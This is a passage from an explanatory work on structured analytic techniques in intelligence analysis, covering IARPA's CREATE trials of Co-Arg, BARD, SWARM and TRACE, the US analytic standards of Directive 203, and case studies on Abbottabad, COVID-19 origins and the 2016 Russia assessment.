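In most of the ACH trials, people worked alone with hypotheses they were given. Analysts also have to think of hypotheses, argue for them and write a report others can follow, and a group might do this better than one person. In January 2017 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, began the CREATE programme (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation) to test that idea. It combined crowds of volunteers with structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures, such as ACH, that make reasoning explicit.

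Four universities each built a system. A separate team from the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc. and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory was responsible for comparing the systems with two controls based on Google Docs. Boicu and colleagues, who built Co-Arg, describe the design.

| System | Built by | Team size | How users produce a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Arg | George Mason University | Up to 12 | Brainstorm together, then each member builds a diagram and writes a report |
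| BARD | Monash University | 12 | Build Bayesian networks in fixed steps, then write a report |
| SWARM | University of Melbourne | 24 | Write competing drafts, rate them and develop the best one |
| TRACE | Syracuse University | 1 | Work alone, with flexible aids |
| Concur | Control | 12 | Write together in Google Docs |
| Conclude | Control | 1 | Write alone in Google Docs |

Volunteers received fictional problems, such as why Finance Minister Goodguy resigned or which missile system the country of Manada is selling to Sindia. Raters scored their reports on the hypotheses and the accuracy of the answer, the structure of the argument, the treatment of sources, and whether the writer identified assumptions and missing information.

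IARPA's targets for the three phases of the programme were *Cohen's d* values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average user of a system with a *d* of 0.25 does better than 60% of the control group, and with a *d* of 1.0, better than 84%.

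*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that so many volunteers dropped out, whichever system they used, that the testers stopped early without any usable data. Even a completed test would have been hard to interpret, because the volunteers chose a system for each problem. If people who like logic puzzles chose the diagram program, its reports would look good whether or not diagrams help. IARPA ended the programme in February 2020, more than a year before the planned finish. The evidence about the four systems therefore comes mainly from the teams that built them.

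### Co-Arg

In the first stage of Co-Arg, team members reword and vote on one another's answers, as three members did in the canister exercise. The team then writes informal arguments, attaches evidence to them and rates the credibility of the evidence. If three members rate a report "barely likely", "likely" and "more than likely" to be true, the team's rating is "likely".

After the joint work, each member works alone in the diagram program Cogent, so a team of six produces six reports. Boicu and colleagues estimate that members spend 40% of their time on the joint work and 60% on their own. Because all six reports build on the same joint work, they are less independent than they look. If the team never thought of the true answer, it will probably be missing from all six.

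Cogent's warnings about one-sided arguments, settling on an answer too early and incomplete evidence come at the end. It is unknown whether they improve anyone's conclusions. Boicu and colleagues mention internal tests with teams of three to six but give no scores, and no controlled trial of Co-Arg seems to have been published. The warning about one-sided arguments may also rarely be needed, since few of the untrained analysts in the tribe experiment counted only the favourable evidence.

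### BARD

*BARD* (Nicholson, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) has groups build a Bayesian network using the *Delphi method*, in which members give their opinions anonymously, see what the others said, and revise. The group works in six steps: understand the problem, choose the variables, draw the arrows, enter the probabilities, test the network on different scenarios, and write the report. At each step, members must finish their own version before they can see anyone else's. A facilitator can then combine the versions. The program drafts some of the explanation from the network.

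The network is meant to prevent mistakes such as failing to *explain away*. Suppose only a thief or an employee who had lost the key could have forced the canister's locker, and either one certainly would have. Before anyone sees the lock, the probability of theft is 20% and that of a lost key is 30%, and the two are independent. The forced lock raises the probability of theft to 45%. If an employee then admits to losing the key and breaking the lock, that explains the damage, and the probability of theft returns to 20%. People tend not to lower their estimate enough at this point, but a network makes the full adjustment automatically.

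Korb and colleagues expected IARPA's test to fail, so they ran their own. They paid 256 people and randomly assigned 198 to 25 BARD teams and 58 to work alone in Google's office programs. The people working alone also learned to calculate probabilities with pen and paper. Participants worked on problems over five weeks, and two of the problems had a second part with new evidence.

| Problem | Average score, individuals | Average score, BARD teams | Reports (individuals, teams) |
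|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | 27% | 57% | 44, 25 |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 23% | 47% | 29, 23 |
| Kernel Error, part 2 | 18% | 62% | 29, 23 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 10% | 23% | 23, 21 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 19% | 34% | 23, 21 |

Scores are low partly because the marking scheme gave points for specific remarks that people often leave out. Korb and colleagues measure the gap with Glass's Δ, which is like Cohen's *d* but uses only the control group's standard deviation. The gap was 1.6 for Smoking and Cancer, 2.2 for Kernel Error and 1.4 for Cyberattack, well above IARPA's target for the final phase.

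The BARD reports had a recognisable format, so the researchers disguised 30 reports as coming from the other group. The disguise made no detectable difference to the marks.

A more serious doubt is that the trial compared BARD teams with individuals. A typical BARD team had about five active members. If five people worked alone and someone always picked the best of their reports, that report would on average be about 1.2 standard deviations better than a typical one, which is about two-thirds of BARD's average advantage of 1.7. Nobody can always pick the best report, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how much a team might gain without any network. Korb and colleagues think it highly unlikely that groups using Google Docs could have outperformed BARD groups on these problems, but they did not test any such groups.

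*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Desai and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier laboratory experiment that avoids this doubt, in which BARD's network software helped people even without a team. In the experiment, 59 people worked alone on three problems, using either the software or a blank Word document. Those with the software scored 48% on average and the others 32% (Δ = 0.85). On the questions that asked directly for an answer and gave no marks for explanations, the scores were 48% and 20% (Δ = 1.62).

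It is less clear whether working in a team helps. Korb and colleagues point out that BARD's advantage over its controls was twice as large in the team trial as in the laboratory, and take this as some evidence for working in groups. But the BARD teams averaged 41%, less than the 48% for individuals using BARD in the laboratory. The advantage was larger in the team trial because the controls scored much lower, at 17% instead of 32%. The two trials are hard to compare because the laboratory participants may have been more able and could earn bonuses for good answers. A separate experiment by the BARD researchers provides better evidence, since people improved their choice of variables and arrows after seeing other people's versions.

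All of these problems suited Bayesian networks, and most came from the BARD team's own psychologists. The problem texts also gave the probabilities, so participants had to combine numbers but didn't have to estimate them. An analyst who finds a forced lock and has no statistics on forced locks has to do both. The trials don't show that people can estimate probabilities well, but they do show that a network prevents mistakes in the calculation. This is useful because min-max and the ACH count can even rank the hypotheses in the wrong order.

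### SWARM and TRACE

SWARM gives its users much more freedom. In *Crowdsourcing security intelligence* (2018), van Gelder, who worked on it, compares it to the way honeybees choose a new home. Scouts inspect different sites and dance to advertise them, and other bees check the sites themselves. The swarm picks the best site about nine times in ten. He says intelligence organisations often have one person write a draft that everyone else corrects instead, as if the bees had visited a single site and discussed how to improve it.

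On SWARM, any member can post a draft under a pseudonym, and the others comment on it and rate it from 0 to 100. The draft with the highest average rating becomes the template for the team's report, as *Better Together* describes. Members can borrow good ideas from the losing drafts. Optional "lenses" include a prompt to consider alternative hypotheses. According to Hunt Lab's *The SWARM Platform*, a core group writes the full analyses, while many members only review, find sources or edit.

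The SWARM team tested its platform on professional analysts in *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020). Groups using SWARM wrote better-reasoned reports than the analysts did with their organisations' normal tools and methods, with a Cohen's *d* of 1.37. If scores follow a bell curve, the average SWARM report was better reasoned than about 91% of the ordinary ones. This is the most relevant result for intelligence agencies because it compares SWARM with how analysts normally work. But the analysts changed their software, technique and way of collaborating at the same time, so the result cannot show which change helped.

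IARPA also cites a practical use of SWARM. In April 2020, about a hundred researchers from eight Australian universities spent three weeks using it to write "Roadmap to Recovery", a report on how the country might relax its COVID-19 restrictions. This shows that a large group can write a long report quickly on the platform, but no second group wrote one without it for comparison.

The most direct comparison of required and optional structure comes from research on TRACE. In *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning*, Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2021) compared people who worked unaided, people who followed a technique with a fixed order of steps, and people who used TRACE's flexible version. The people using the flexible version reasoned best. Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018) also reported that a light structure works better than a rigid one.

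This fits the disappointing results for ACH, whose eight steps come in a fixed order. Following a fixed order takes attention that an analyst might otherwise give to the problem, and it doesn't help if the procedure is faulty, as ACH's counting rule is. BARD is the exception, but its rigid part is a calculation that people do badly in their heads. It seems reasonable to impose structure on steps that have a right method, such as combining probabilities that depend on one another, and to leave the rest optional.

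There is also a good case for having people form their own view before they see anyone else's. The honeybees' method depends on this, because a bee that danced for a site it had not visited would add noise. BARD enforces it by showing users a report's average rating only after they have rated the report themselves, while SWARM's rating system does not obviously require it. SWARM's researchers had some teams work separately for the first 24 hours and let others talk from the start, but the published study that used those teams' answers pooled the two groups and did not report which did better.

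### Courses in argument mapping

Learning to draw argument diagrams can also help people reason better without them. *Argument mapping* means drawing the reasoning in a text as boxes joined by lines. Students in the Reason! project at the University of Melbourne practised it with a program called Reason!Able. In *How to Improve Critical Thinking Using Educational Technology*, van Gelder reported that they appeared to make "dramatic gains" between tests taken before and after the course. Students may also improve because they are at university or because the second test is familiar, so a comparison with other courses is more useful. Korb and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis by Claudia Alvarez Ortiz, which found that a one-semester course with argument mapping raised critical thinking scores by at best about 0.6 standard deviations more than other courses.

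Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, studied a 12-week undergraduate seminar in which students met weekly to diagram the arguments in passages from philosophy papers. The students improved 0.71 standard deviations more than a control group on the logical reasoning questions of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Graders who did not know which course each student had taken also rated the seminar students' final essays 0.87 standard deviations higher than those from a parallel lecture course. Neither task involved drawing a diagram, so the skill seems to transfer to ordinary reading and writing.

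However, the students were not randomly assigned, and a seminar with weekly exercises differs from a lecture course in more than its diagrams. Some of the gain may come from regular practice with feedback. The tests also use arguments that someone else has written out, usually with all the premises supplied. An analyst working on the missing canister has to find the premises, judge whether Ralph is honest and notice that nobody has searched the other rooms. The course may well help with these tasks, but the tests don't measure them.

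Korb and colleagues use the 0.6 from argument mapping to show how ambitious IARPA's final target of 1.0 was. The comparison is a little unfair to the courses, because BARD's users had the program while they solved the problems, but the students were tested without one.

### Training and dropout

A 12-week seminar is long for a working analyst, and IARPA allowed the CREATE teams four hours of training before the first problem. Standard commercial courses in Bayesian networks take two or three days. In the team trial, BARD's users had two hours of online lessons, plus webinars that worked through the solutions to earlier problems. In the laboratory, BARD's users had three and a half hours of training, and the control group had one and a half.

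Longer training led more people to quit. Korb and colleagues say that in IARPA's abandoned test, the share of volunteers who quit during training was roughly proportional to its length. In their own trial, 29% of those assigned to BARD dropped out during training, compared with 12% of the controls. After training, BARD users were slightly more likely to stay than controls, and by the last week about half of each group had left. Payment, fixed weekly sessions and teams large enough to continue after members left kept the trial going.

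Half the original participants left, which makes the scores harder to interpret because those who stayed were probably more capable. The dropout probably does not explain BARD's advantage, since the control group lost as many people, and losing a weak member changes a team's report less than losing a weak individual changes the control group's average. For an agency, a tool that half of all paid volunteers abandon in six weeks may suit a few enthusiasts better than a whole office. Teams also need more labour, since five people in a two-hour session spend ten person-hours on a report.

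MITRE tested Toulmin-style argument structures as an aid for analysts and found only partial support for the expectations that they would be easy to understand and that they would represent the argument of the original article.

### Well reasoned and correct

CREATE's goal was better reasoning, and most of these trials scored reports on their reasoning, not just on whether the answer was right. In a 2009 lecture, Heuer argued that the quality of the analysis is a better test of a technique such as ACH than accuracy, which depends on what anyone could have known at the time. He has a point, since an analyst can reason well from misleading evidence and still be wrong. But accuracy still matters, because a minister who reads the report mainly wants to know what happened to the canister.

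Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, measured how closely the judged quality of a team's reasoning matches the accuracy of its answer. Teams of 5 to 21 people in the SWARM project solved problems with known answers, including logic questions, probability puzzles and finding where a photograph was taken, and wrote 279 explanations of their answers. The researchers then showed people two explanations for the same problem and asked which team had justified its answer better. When one answer was more accurate than the other, 218 online workers chose its explanation 62% of the time and people with expertise in judging reasoning chose it 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

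This matters for SWARM, where ratings decide which draft the team submits. If raters' mistakes were independent, adding raters would help. The majority of 11 workers who are each right 62% of the time would then pick the more accurate of two answers about 80% of the time. However, the workers agreed 71% of the time, when independent mistakes would give only 53%. The experts agreed 81% of the time, when independence would give 62%. So the raters probably share an idea of good reasoning that is partly separate from accuracy, and adding more of them will not remove that part. The raters also preferred the explanations of larger teams, up to 82% of the time in some comparisons. Larger teams may have been right more often, but they may also have written fuller explanations.

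Scores for reasoning from a single rater are also unreliable. In *Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence*, a Melbourne research group reports poor agreement between individual raters using the US agencies' standard rating scale, though averages over several raters agree better. The group adds that too little is known about whether the scale measures the quality of reasoning.

The link between reasoning and accuracy is probably weaker in real intelligence work than in these puzzles, most of which included all the information needed to solve them. A 2002 report on Iraq's weapons that labelled every assumption would have scored far better for reasoning than the estimate the agencies issued, but its main conclusion could still have been wrong.

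## How do intelligence agencies use the method?

IARPA's volunteers tested tools that analysts might use one day. Under the agencies' own rules, analysts must consider rival hypotheses and disclose their assumptions, but they can choose whether to fill in a matrix, draw a diagram or do neither.

### From Heuer's articles to a federal law

Heuer wrote his articles for colleagues inside the CIA. In the 1990s Douglas MacEachin, the head of analysis who introduced linchpin analysis, set standards for the whole directorate. The *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* traces his ideas partly to his earlier work on arms control, where policy officials told him bluntly which reports helped them. In his foreword to Heuer's book, which the CIA published, he asks how often a logically sound forecast proved badly wrong because one plausible premise was false. Sometimes the analysts already had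 information that should have made them doubt the premise.

Outside investigators then criticised the agencies for leaving alternatives unexamined. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not analysed how terrorists might use a hijacked aircraft as a weapon, although suicide attacks were already a common tactic. The WMD Commission made a similar complaint about Iraq a year later. Between the two reports, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which McMahon (2024) describes in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* as a response to the faulty Iraq estimate.

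The act created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies. The director must make somebody responsible for checking that the agencies' reports are objective, timely and independent of politics, and must ensure that agencies carry out "alternative analysis" where appropriate. In *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart (2015) reads the act as a mandate to use structured analytic techniques. This reading is a little too strong, because an analyst can examine an alternative carefully without following any named technique.

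The agencies' handbooks are similarly permissive. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (March 2009) describes twelve techniques in three groups. Diagnostic techniques, such as ACH and the key assumptions check, make an argument easier to inspect. Contrarian techniques, such as devil's advocacy, challenge a judgement analysts already hold. Imaginative techniques, such as brainstorming, produce new possibilities. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the US military, has its own primer and expects analysts to choose the techniques that suit their subject.

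Britain took a similar path after Lord Butler's 2004 review of its intelligence on Iraq. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, appointed a professional head of intelligence analysis to set standards and organise training. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, values structured techniques because other people can audit the reasoning, and cites formal reviews of intelligence products in the Cabinet Office.

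Borg and Gustafson (2025), in *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations*, find that American training treats structured analytic techniques as separate tools, while European training tends to present them as parts of one research method. They also find that younger European analysts, who have had the training from the start, see more value in it than older ones do.

### What Directive 203 requires

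The US rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The directive dates from 2007. As of August 2026, the ODNI web page *IC Analytic Standards* listed two revisions, in January 2015 and June 2023. The 2023 revision made annual training in the standards compulsory.

Under the directive, analysts should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when the main judgement is very uncertain or when an unlikely event would have serious consequences. They should also list observations that would make each alternative more or less likely, as in the last step of Heuer's procedure. When an assumption is central to an argument or fills a gap in the evidence, they should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

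Analysts express probabilities with a fixed set of terms. The British scale, the probability yardstick, uses similar terms with different boundaries.

| US term | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
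| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

American analysts would call an event with a 42% probability "unlikely", while British analysts would call it a "realistic possibility". The terms also cover wide ranges of probability. Two American analysts who put a hypothesis at 56% and 79% would both write "likely", although the second analyst's odds are about three times the first's. Combining the terms adds to the uncertainty. If an argument has three steps, and each is "likely" given the earlier ones, the probability that all three hold can be anywhere from 17% to 51%.

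Analysts may also state their confidence, meaning how good the basis for the judgement is. They must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. "Low confidence" means that the sources are poor or few, or that the judgement depends heavily on assumptions, not that the event is unlikely.

Each agency must review its own reports against these standards, and ODNI reviews a selection from every agency. The reviewers check whether a report discusses alternatives and assumptions, but they don't check later whether it was right. Agencies can therefore learn from the reviews whether analysts follow the standards, but not whether doing so improves their judgement.

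### How often analysts use the techniques

In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), Artner, Girven and Bruce looked for the techniques in finished reports. Their employer, the RAND Corporation, often works for the US government.

| Reports | Number read | Visible use of a technique | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA intelligence assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Scenarios (3), assumptions check, Team A/Team B, indicators |
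| National Intelligence Council, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | Scenarios (2), "what if" exercise, indicators |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency, four topics, 2013 | 20 | 8 | Scenarios (5), brainstorming, indicators, historical analogies |

In a Team A/Team B exercise, two groups each argue for a different hypothesis. Indicators are signs that analysts agree in advance to watch for. The National Intelligence Council writes joint assessments for all the agencies.

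Altogether, 18 of the 63 reports (29%) visibly used a technique, and none used ACH. Analysts may have filled in a matrix and left it out of the report, but Artner and colleagues think this unlikely for most of the CIA papers, because nearly all of them included a note on how the analysts had worked. The CIA papers were the longest kind that the agency publishes as current intelligence. Longer papers have more room for a technique, so the share among all reports is probably lower.

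ACH may be absent partly because of the reports' subjects. Every report that used a technique dealt with how something might develop, such as a country's stability, while ACH suits questions of fact, like what happened to the canister. But some of the reports that used no technique dealt with questions of fact, and Artner and colleagues thought an assumptions check would have made the reasoning in those reports clearer.

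Reports written without a technique were often excellent on the facts. Their usual weakness was to describe one future, in which current trends continued, without stating or questioning the assumptions behind it. Reports written with a technique covered more outcomes and separated assumptions from judgements more clearly. The techniques may not have caused the difference, since analysts who tend to consider alternatives may also be more likely to use a technique.

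Almost everyone whom Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts find the techniques too slow, especially for reports due at short notice. Supporters reply that using them early saves time later, when colleagues edit the report and other agencies comment on it. Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one US agency casts some doubt on the complaint. One in three never used the techniques, but those under more time pressure were not significantly less likely to use them (p = 0.74). Use was more clearly linked to training and, less strongly, to believing that the techniques were valuable. Some analysts may blame time pressure when they simply never got into the habit of using the techniques, though a sample of 80 is too small to rule out a modest effect of time pressure.

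A later, smaller survey at a US fusion centre, where federal, state and local agencies share information about threats, suggests another reason. Coulthart says most analysts find the techniques useful, "just not for them".

The order of work also matters. An analyst with a new question typically reads the agency's published work on it and the latest reports, forms an answer, discusses it with colleagues and sends a draft for review. A technique applied at the end of this process tests a judgement that the analyst, and often the agency, already holds. If that judgement changes, policymakers may take the new answer as an admission that the old one was wrong. Heuer therefore made listing the hypotheses the first step. The directive does not specify when an analyst should consider alternatives, so a paragraph added the day before publication can satisfy it.

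### Was bin Laden in Abbottabad?

In August 2010 the CIA traced a man who had once carried messages for Osama bin Laden to a large house in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Walls up to 18 feet high surrounded the house, which had no telephone or internet connection, and the people inside burned their rubbish. A family that almost never went out lived on the upper floors. A tall man walked laps around the garden, but no camera caught his face. Participants later described the debate that followed to the journalists Mark Bowden and Peter Bergen.

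Most of these facts fitted several hypotheses. A drug dealer might also want high walls, and the courier might have left al-Qaeda to work for one. Another al-Qaeda leader could have been hiding there, or bin Laden's family could have been living there without him. The courier's past was strong evidence against the hypothesis that an ordinary criminal lived there, but hardly counted against another al-Qaeda leader. The hidden family was more useful evidence, because its size and make-up roughly matched what the CIA expected of bin Laden's.

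By spring 2011, the leader of the CIA team put the probability that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound at 95%, and many other analysts put it at about 80%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60%. Late in the process, officials asked a group of analysts from outside the team to look for other explanations, and one of them put it at 40%. None of the outside analysts proposed an explanation that was more likely than bin Laden being there.

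Morell attributed the spread to differences in experience, since everyone had much the same information. Analysts who had spent years successfully tracking terrorists trusted the case, while those who had worked on Iraq in 2002 remembered a circumstantial case that had seemed at least as strong.

The four people had studied the same evidence, so their estimates of 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% reflect different readings of it, and a plain average of 69% is more sensible. If each had started from even odds and studied independent evidence, Bayes' rule would multiply their odds and give 99%.

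President Obama complained that the range of numbers disguised the uncertainty instead of informing him, and he treated the question as a coin toss. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser have since argued that advisers can always reduce a range like this to a single figure without losing anything that matters for the immediate choice. They see the range instead as a guide to how far the estimate might move if the president waited for more information. In this case, the CIA had already tried and failed to photograph the man, and waiting increased the risk of a leak.

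Obama ordered the raid, which killed bin Laden in May 2011. His choice implies that he would have accepted the risk at 50%, so the difference between 50% and 69% did not matter to him, though it would have mattered to a president who wanted to be two-thirds sure. The outcome doesn't prove that the team leader's 95% was the best reading of the evidence, since events with a 60% probability also happen more often than not.

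### Where did COVID-19 come from?

The Abbottabad raid settled whether bin Laden was there, but nobody has established whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with an infected animal or an accident connected with research in Wuhan. The US agencies have published summaries that show how their positions have changed.

| Position | August 2021 | June 2023 | After the CIA's change, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
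| Natural exposure to an animal more likely | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Research-related incident more likely | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Undecided | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The first row covers the National Intelligence Council and four agencies that ODNI did not name, all with low confidence. The FBI favoured a laboratory-associated incident from the start, with moderate confidence. The Department of Energy, which runs national laboratories, reached the same conclusion in early 2023, with low confidence and for different reasons. In January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, also with low confidence, and added that both explanations remained plausible. The last column is based on the assumption that no other agency had changed its position by then.

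The agencies had broadly the same evidence. In the 2021 summary, ODNI attributed their disagreement to differences in how they weighed intelligence reports and scientific publications, and to gaps in both. The agencies that favoured a natural origin pointed to the many ways people come into contact with infected animals, and to signs that Chinese officials had not known about the virus beforehand. The agency that favoured an accident emphasised the risks of work on coronaviruses.

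Small differences in how agencies weigh evidence can add up to opposite conclusions. In this invented example, agencies A and B both start with odds of 10 to 1 for a natural origin and look at the same three facts.

| Evidence | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| The outbreak began in a city with a major coronavirus laboratory | 5 to 1 for an accident | 10 to 1 for an accident |
| Many early cases had links to a market that sold live animals | 4 to 1 for a natural origin | 2 to 1 for a natural origin |
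| Investigators found no infected animal at the market | 2 to 1 for an accident | 4 to 1 for an accident |
| *Probability of a natural origin* | *80%* | *33%* |

The agencies agree on which hypothesis each item supports, and their estimates of its strength never differ by more than a factor of 2. But B's estimate is more favourable to an accident each time, so their final odds differ by a factor of 8. B might give the market less weight because officials looked for cases there first, which would produce a cluster whatever the origin. A might give the missing animal less weight because traders had removed the live animals before anyone tested them. Both positions are judgements about how the evidence came to exist, and the agencies could investigate each one separately. A reader would learn much more from a published table like this one than from "low confidence".

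A reader can infer very little from the count of agencies, and five against three does not mean a probability of 63%, because the agencies used much of the same evidence and some have more scientists than others. German newspapers reported in 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80% to 95% in 2020. A reader cannot compare that with a US judgement that one origin is "more likely", which might mean 51% or 90%.

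Two agencies could also accept the same account of events and end up in different rows of the table because they define the labels differently. The FBI's hypothesis in the 2021 summary included an infection that a researcher caught while sampling animals in the wild. The virus would then be natural, and the accident would be research-related only because of how the researcher caught it. An agency that took "laboratory leak" to mean an escape from a building could classify the same infection differently.

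### Did Putin want Trump to win?

A third case concerns a leader's intentions. In December 2016 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, assessed Russia's interference in that year's US election. They judged that President Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine trust in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton. They also judged that he "aspired to help" Donald Trump win, the CIA and the FBI with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence.

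Putin may have wanted Trump to win, or he may have expected Clinton to win and wanted to weaken her. Leaking Democratic emails would serve either aim, so the leaks do little to show which hypothesis is right. Only evidence about what Putin thought could do that, and such evidence nearly always comes from a secret source whom the reader cannot question.

The Senate Intelligence Committee, which had a Republican majority, devoted one volume of its five-volume bipartisan inquiry to the assessment. In 2020 it found the analysts' reasoning sound and the split over confidence justified. The analysts it interviewed said they had faced no political pressure.

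Five years later the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, asked the agency's own analysts to look again, and they reported in the *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025). DiResta (2025), in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, notes that they concentrated on the single sentence about what Putin aspired to and questioned whether it deserved "high confidence". TRT World quotes their criticism of a "highly compressed timeline" and of excessive involvement by agency heads, which led to departures from normal drafting and review. But they called the overall assessment "defensible" (The Japan Times, 2025) and did not withdraw the judgement. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Response to DNI Gabbard’s Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (2025) points out that they also credited the assessment's authors with "strong adherence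 to tradecraft standards".

Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee were more critical in their *Majority Staff Report on the Intelligence Community Assessment* (2025). The report came from an inquiry that began in 2017, and it was declassified in July 2025. According to Pentchoukov (2025), the staff accepted most of the judgements but attacked the one about Putin's preference. They wrote that it rested on "one opinion about a text fragment with uncertain meaning" (quoted in The Daily Signal's *How Obama Admin Turned ‘Unverifiable’ Report Into Russiagate Dynamite*). The fragment was an informant's report that Putin was "counting on" Trump's victory. The staff objected that this could refer to the Republican nomination, which Trump won two weeks after the informant's report, and that Directive 203 required the analysts to discuss that reading. According to CBS News, the staff also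 complained that the analysts did not adequately consider the informant's motives, bias and distance from Putin.

The complaint about the fragment is the most useful of these criticisms because it concerns a step in the argument that someone can check. Made-up numbers can illustrate how much it might matter. Suppose a preference for Trump is 95% probable if the fragment refers to the general election, and 60% probable on the other evidence alone if it refers to the nomination. If analysts think the first reading has a 70% chance of being right, the preference is 85% probable. If they think the two readings are equally likely, it is 78% probable. Ignoring the second reading would therefore raise the judgement from "very likely" or "likely" to "almost certain", but would not reverse it. Doubts about the informant would lower these probabilities further.

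The critics also objected to the Steele dossier, a set of unverified reports about Trump and Russia by a former British intelligence officer. Pentchoukov reports that every CIA analyst House staff interviewed opposed including it, and that the FBI threatened to leave the assessment if the others left it out. The Senate committee had found that the assessment summarised the dossier in an annex and did not base its conclusions on it. If so, removing the dossier would not change the probability, but including weak material still damaged trust in the rest of the assessment.

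The reviews are largely compatible, because a hurried process with too few reviewers can reach a reasonable conclusion but overstate confidence in it. None of the reviews rejected the finding that Russia interfered. Public statements went further. ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025) called the assessment manufactured, which is hard to reconcile with a House report that found most of the assessment's judgements sound. Wiggins (2025) reports that the assessment's principal author, now retired, denies any interference from above on the Russia findings.

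The reviewers and their critics all had political reasons to care about the answer. According to the Daily Herald, the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation into Obama officials after the documents came out. Directive 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong, but an analyst who might face prosecutors after a change of government has a strong reason to avoid them.

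### When somebody may be lying

Unlike the rocks a geologist studies, an intelligence officer's sources might try to mislead her. One of the CIA's worst disputes over deception partly influenced Heuer's thinking about rival hypotheses. Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, defected in 1964 and said that the KGB had not recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin. Some CIA officers believed that the KGB had sent him to say so. The CIA imprisoned him for more than three years before deciding that he was a genuine defector.

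In a 1987 article about the affair, Heuer described five ways to judge such a source. Analysts can ask whether the opponent has a motive to deceive, look for contradictions in the story, compare it with information they already trust, estimate what the opponent would have to give up to carry out the deception, or adopt a provisional answer and see whether its predictions come true.

These approaches differ in how well they distinguish genuine defectors from false ones. The CIA could learn little from Nosenko's statement about Oswald, since a genuine defector would have said it if it was true and a false one would have said it regardless. He also exaggerated his rank, but this was only slightly more informative, because genuine defectors also try to impress. What the Soviets would have to give up for a deception can separate the hypotheses much better. Suppose the CIA thinks a defector is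 30% likely to be genuine, and that a genuine defector has a 50% chance of giving away a valuable Soviet secret while a false one has a 5% chance. If he gives one away, the probability that he is genuine rises to 81%.

Deception is a difficult hypothesis to rank because it can explain any evidence. If an opponent hides a weapon perfectly, an empty warehouse fits the hypothesis as well as a full one. Heuer's advice to keep deception on the list is sensible at the start, but analysts who never lower its probability as searches keep finding nothing repeat the mistake the agencies made about Iraq. It helps if analysts list early the evidence that even a careful deceiver could not hide.

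Secrecy also limits who can check an argument. The analyst often knows a source only by a short description, and the officers who protect the source have reason to keep that description vague. Directive 203 calls for details such as the source's access, motivation and possible bias. Artner and colleagues found that few of the 63 reports consistently described the quality and reliability of their sources.

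### Psychology, logic or knowledge of the subject

Agencies teach the techniques mainly as a cure for bias. Leon Niemoczynski's article in the September 2025 issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, attacks this idea as well as the ACH count. It argues that Heuer reduced analysis to psychology, when its purpose is to produce knowledge. A minister learns nothing about Iran from an analyst's awareness of their own biases. A conclusion is worth believing because of the logic that connects it to the evidence, and that logic doesn't depend on how anyone's brain works.

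Niemoczynski calls Heuer and Randolph Pherson's approach *psychologism*. Pherson has argued that analysts need not understand how deduction, induction and abduction differ as long as their reports are useful. Niemoczynski replies that nobody can improve a tool, or know when to use a different one, without understanding why it works. He contrasts Heuer and Pherson with *formalists* such as James Bruce, a co-author of the RAND study, who define intelligence as justified true belief. He thinks the formalists have the better theory but never explain how an analyst should apply it.

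Both sides have good examples. An unbiased analyst who followed ACH's count would still rank the wrong hypothesis first, because the fault is in the arithmetic. But logic doesn't explain why people who see a shortened list of causes fail to notice the gaps, and an agency has to know about this mistake to prevent it. Niemoczynski is less reliable on the experiments. He writes that only one proper academic study of ACH exists, but this overlooks Whitesmith's test and the experiment with the graffiti cases.

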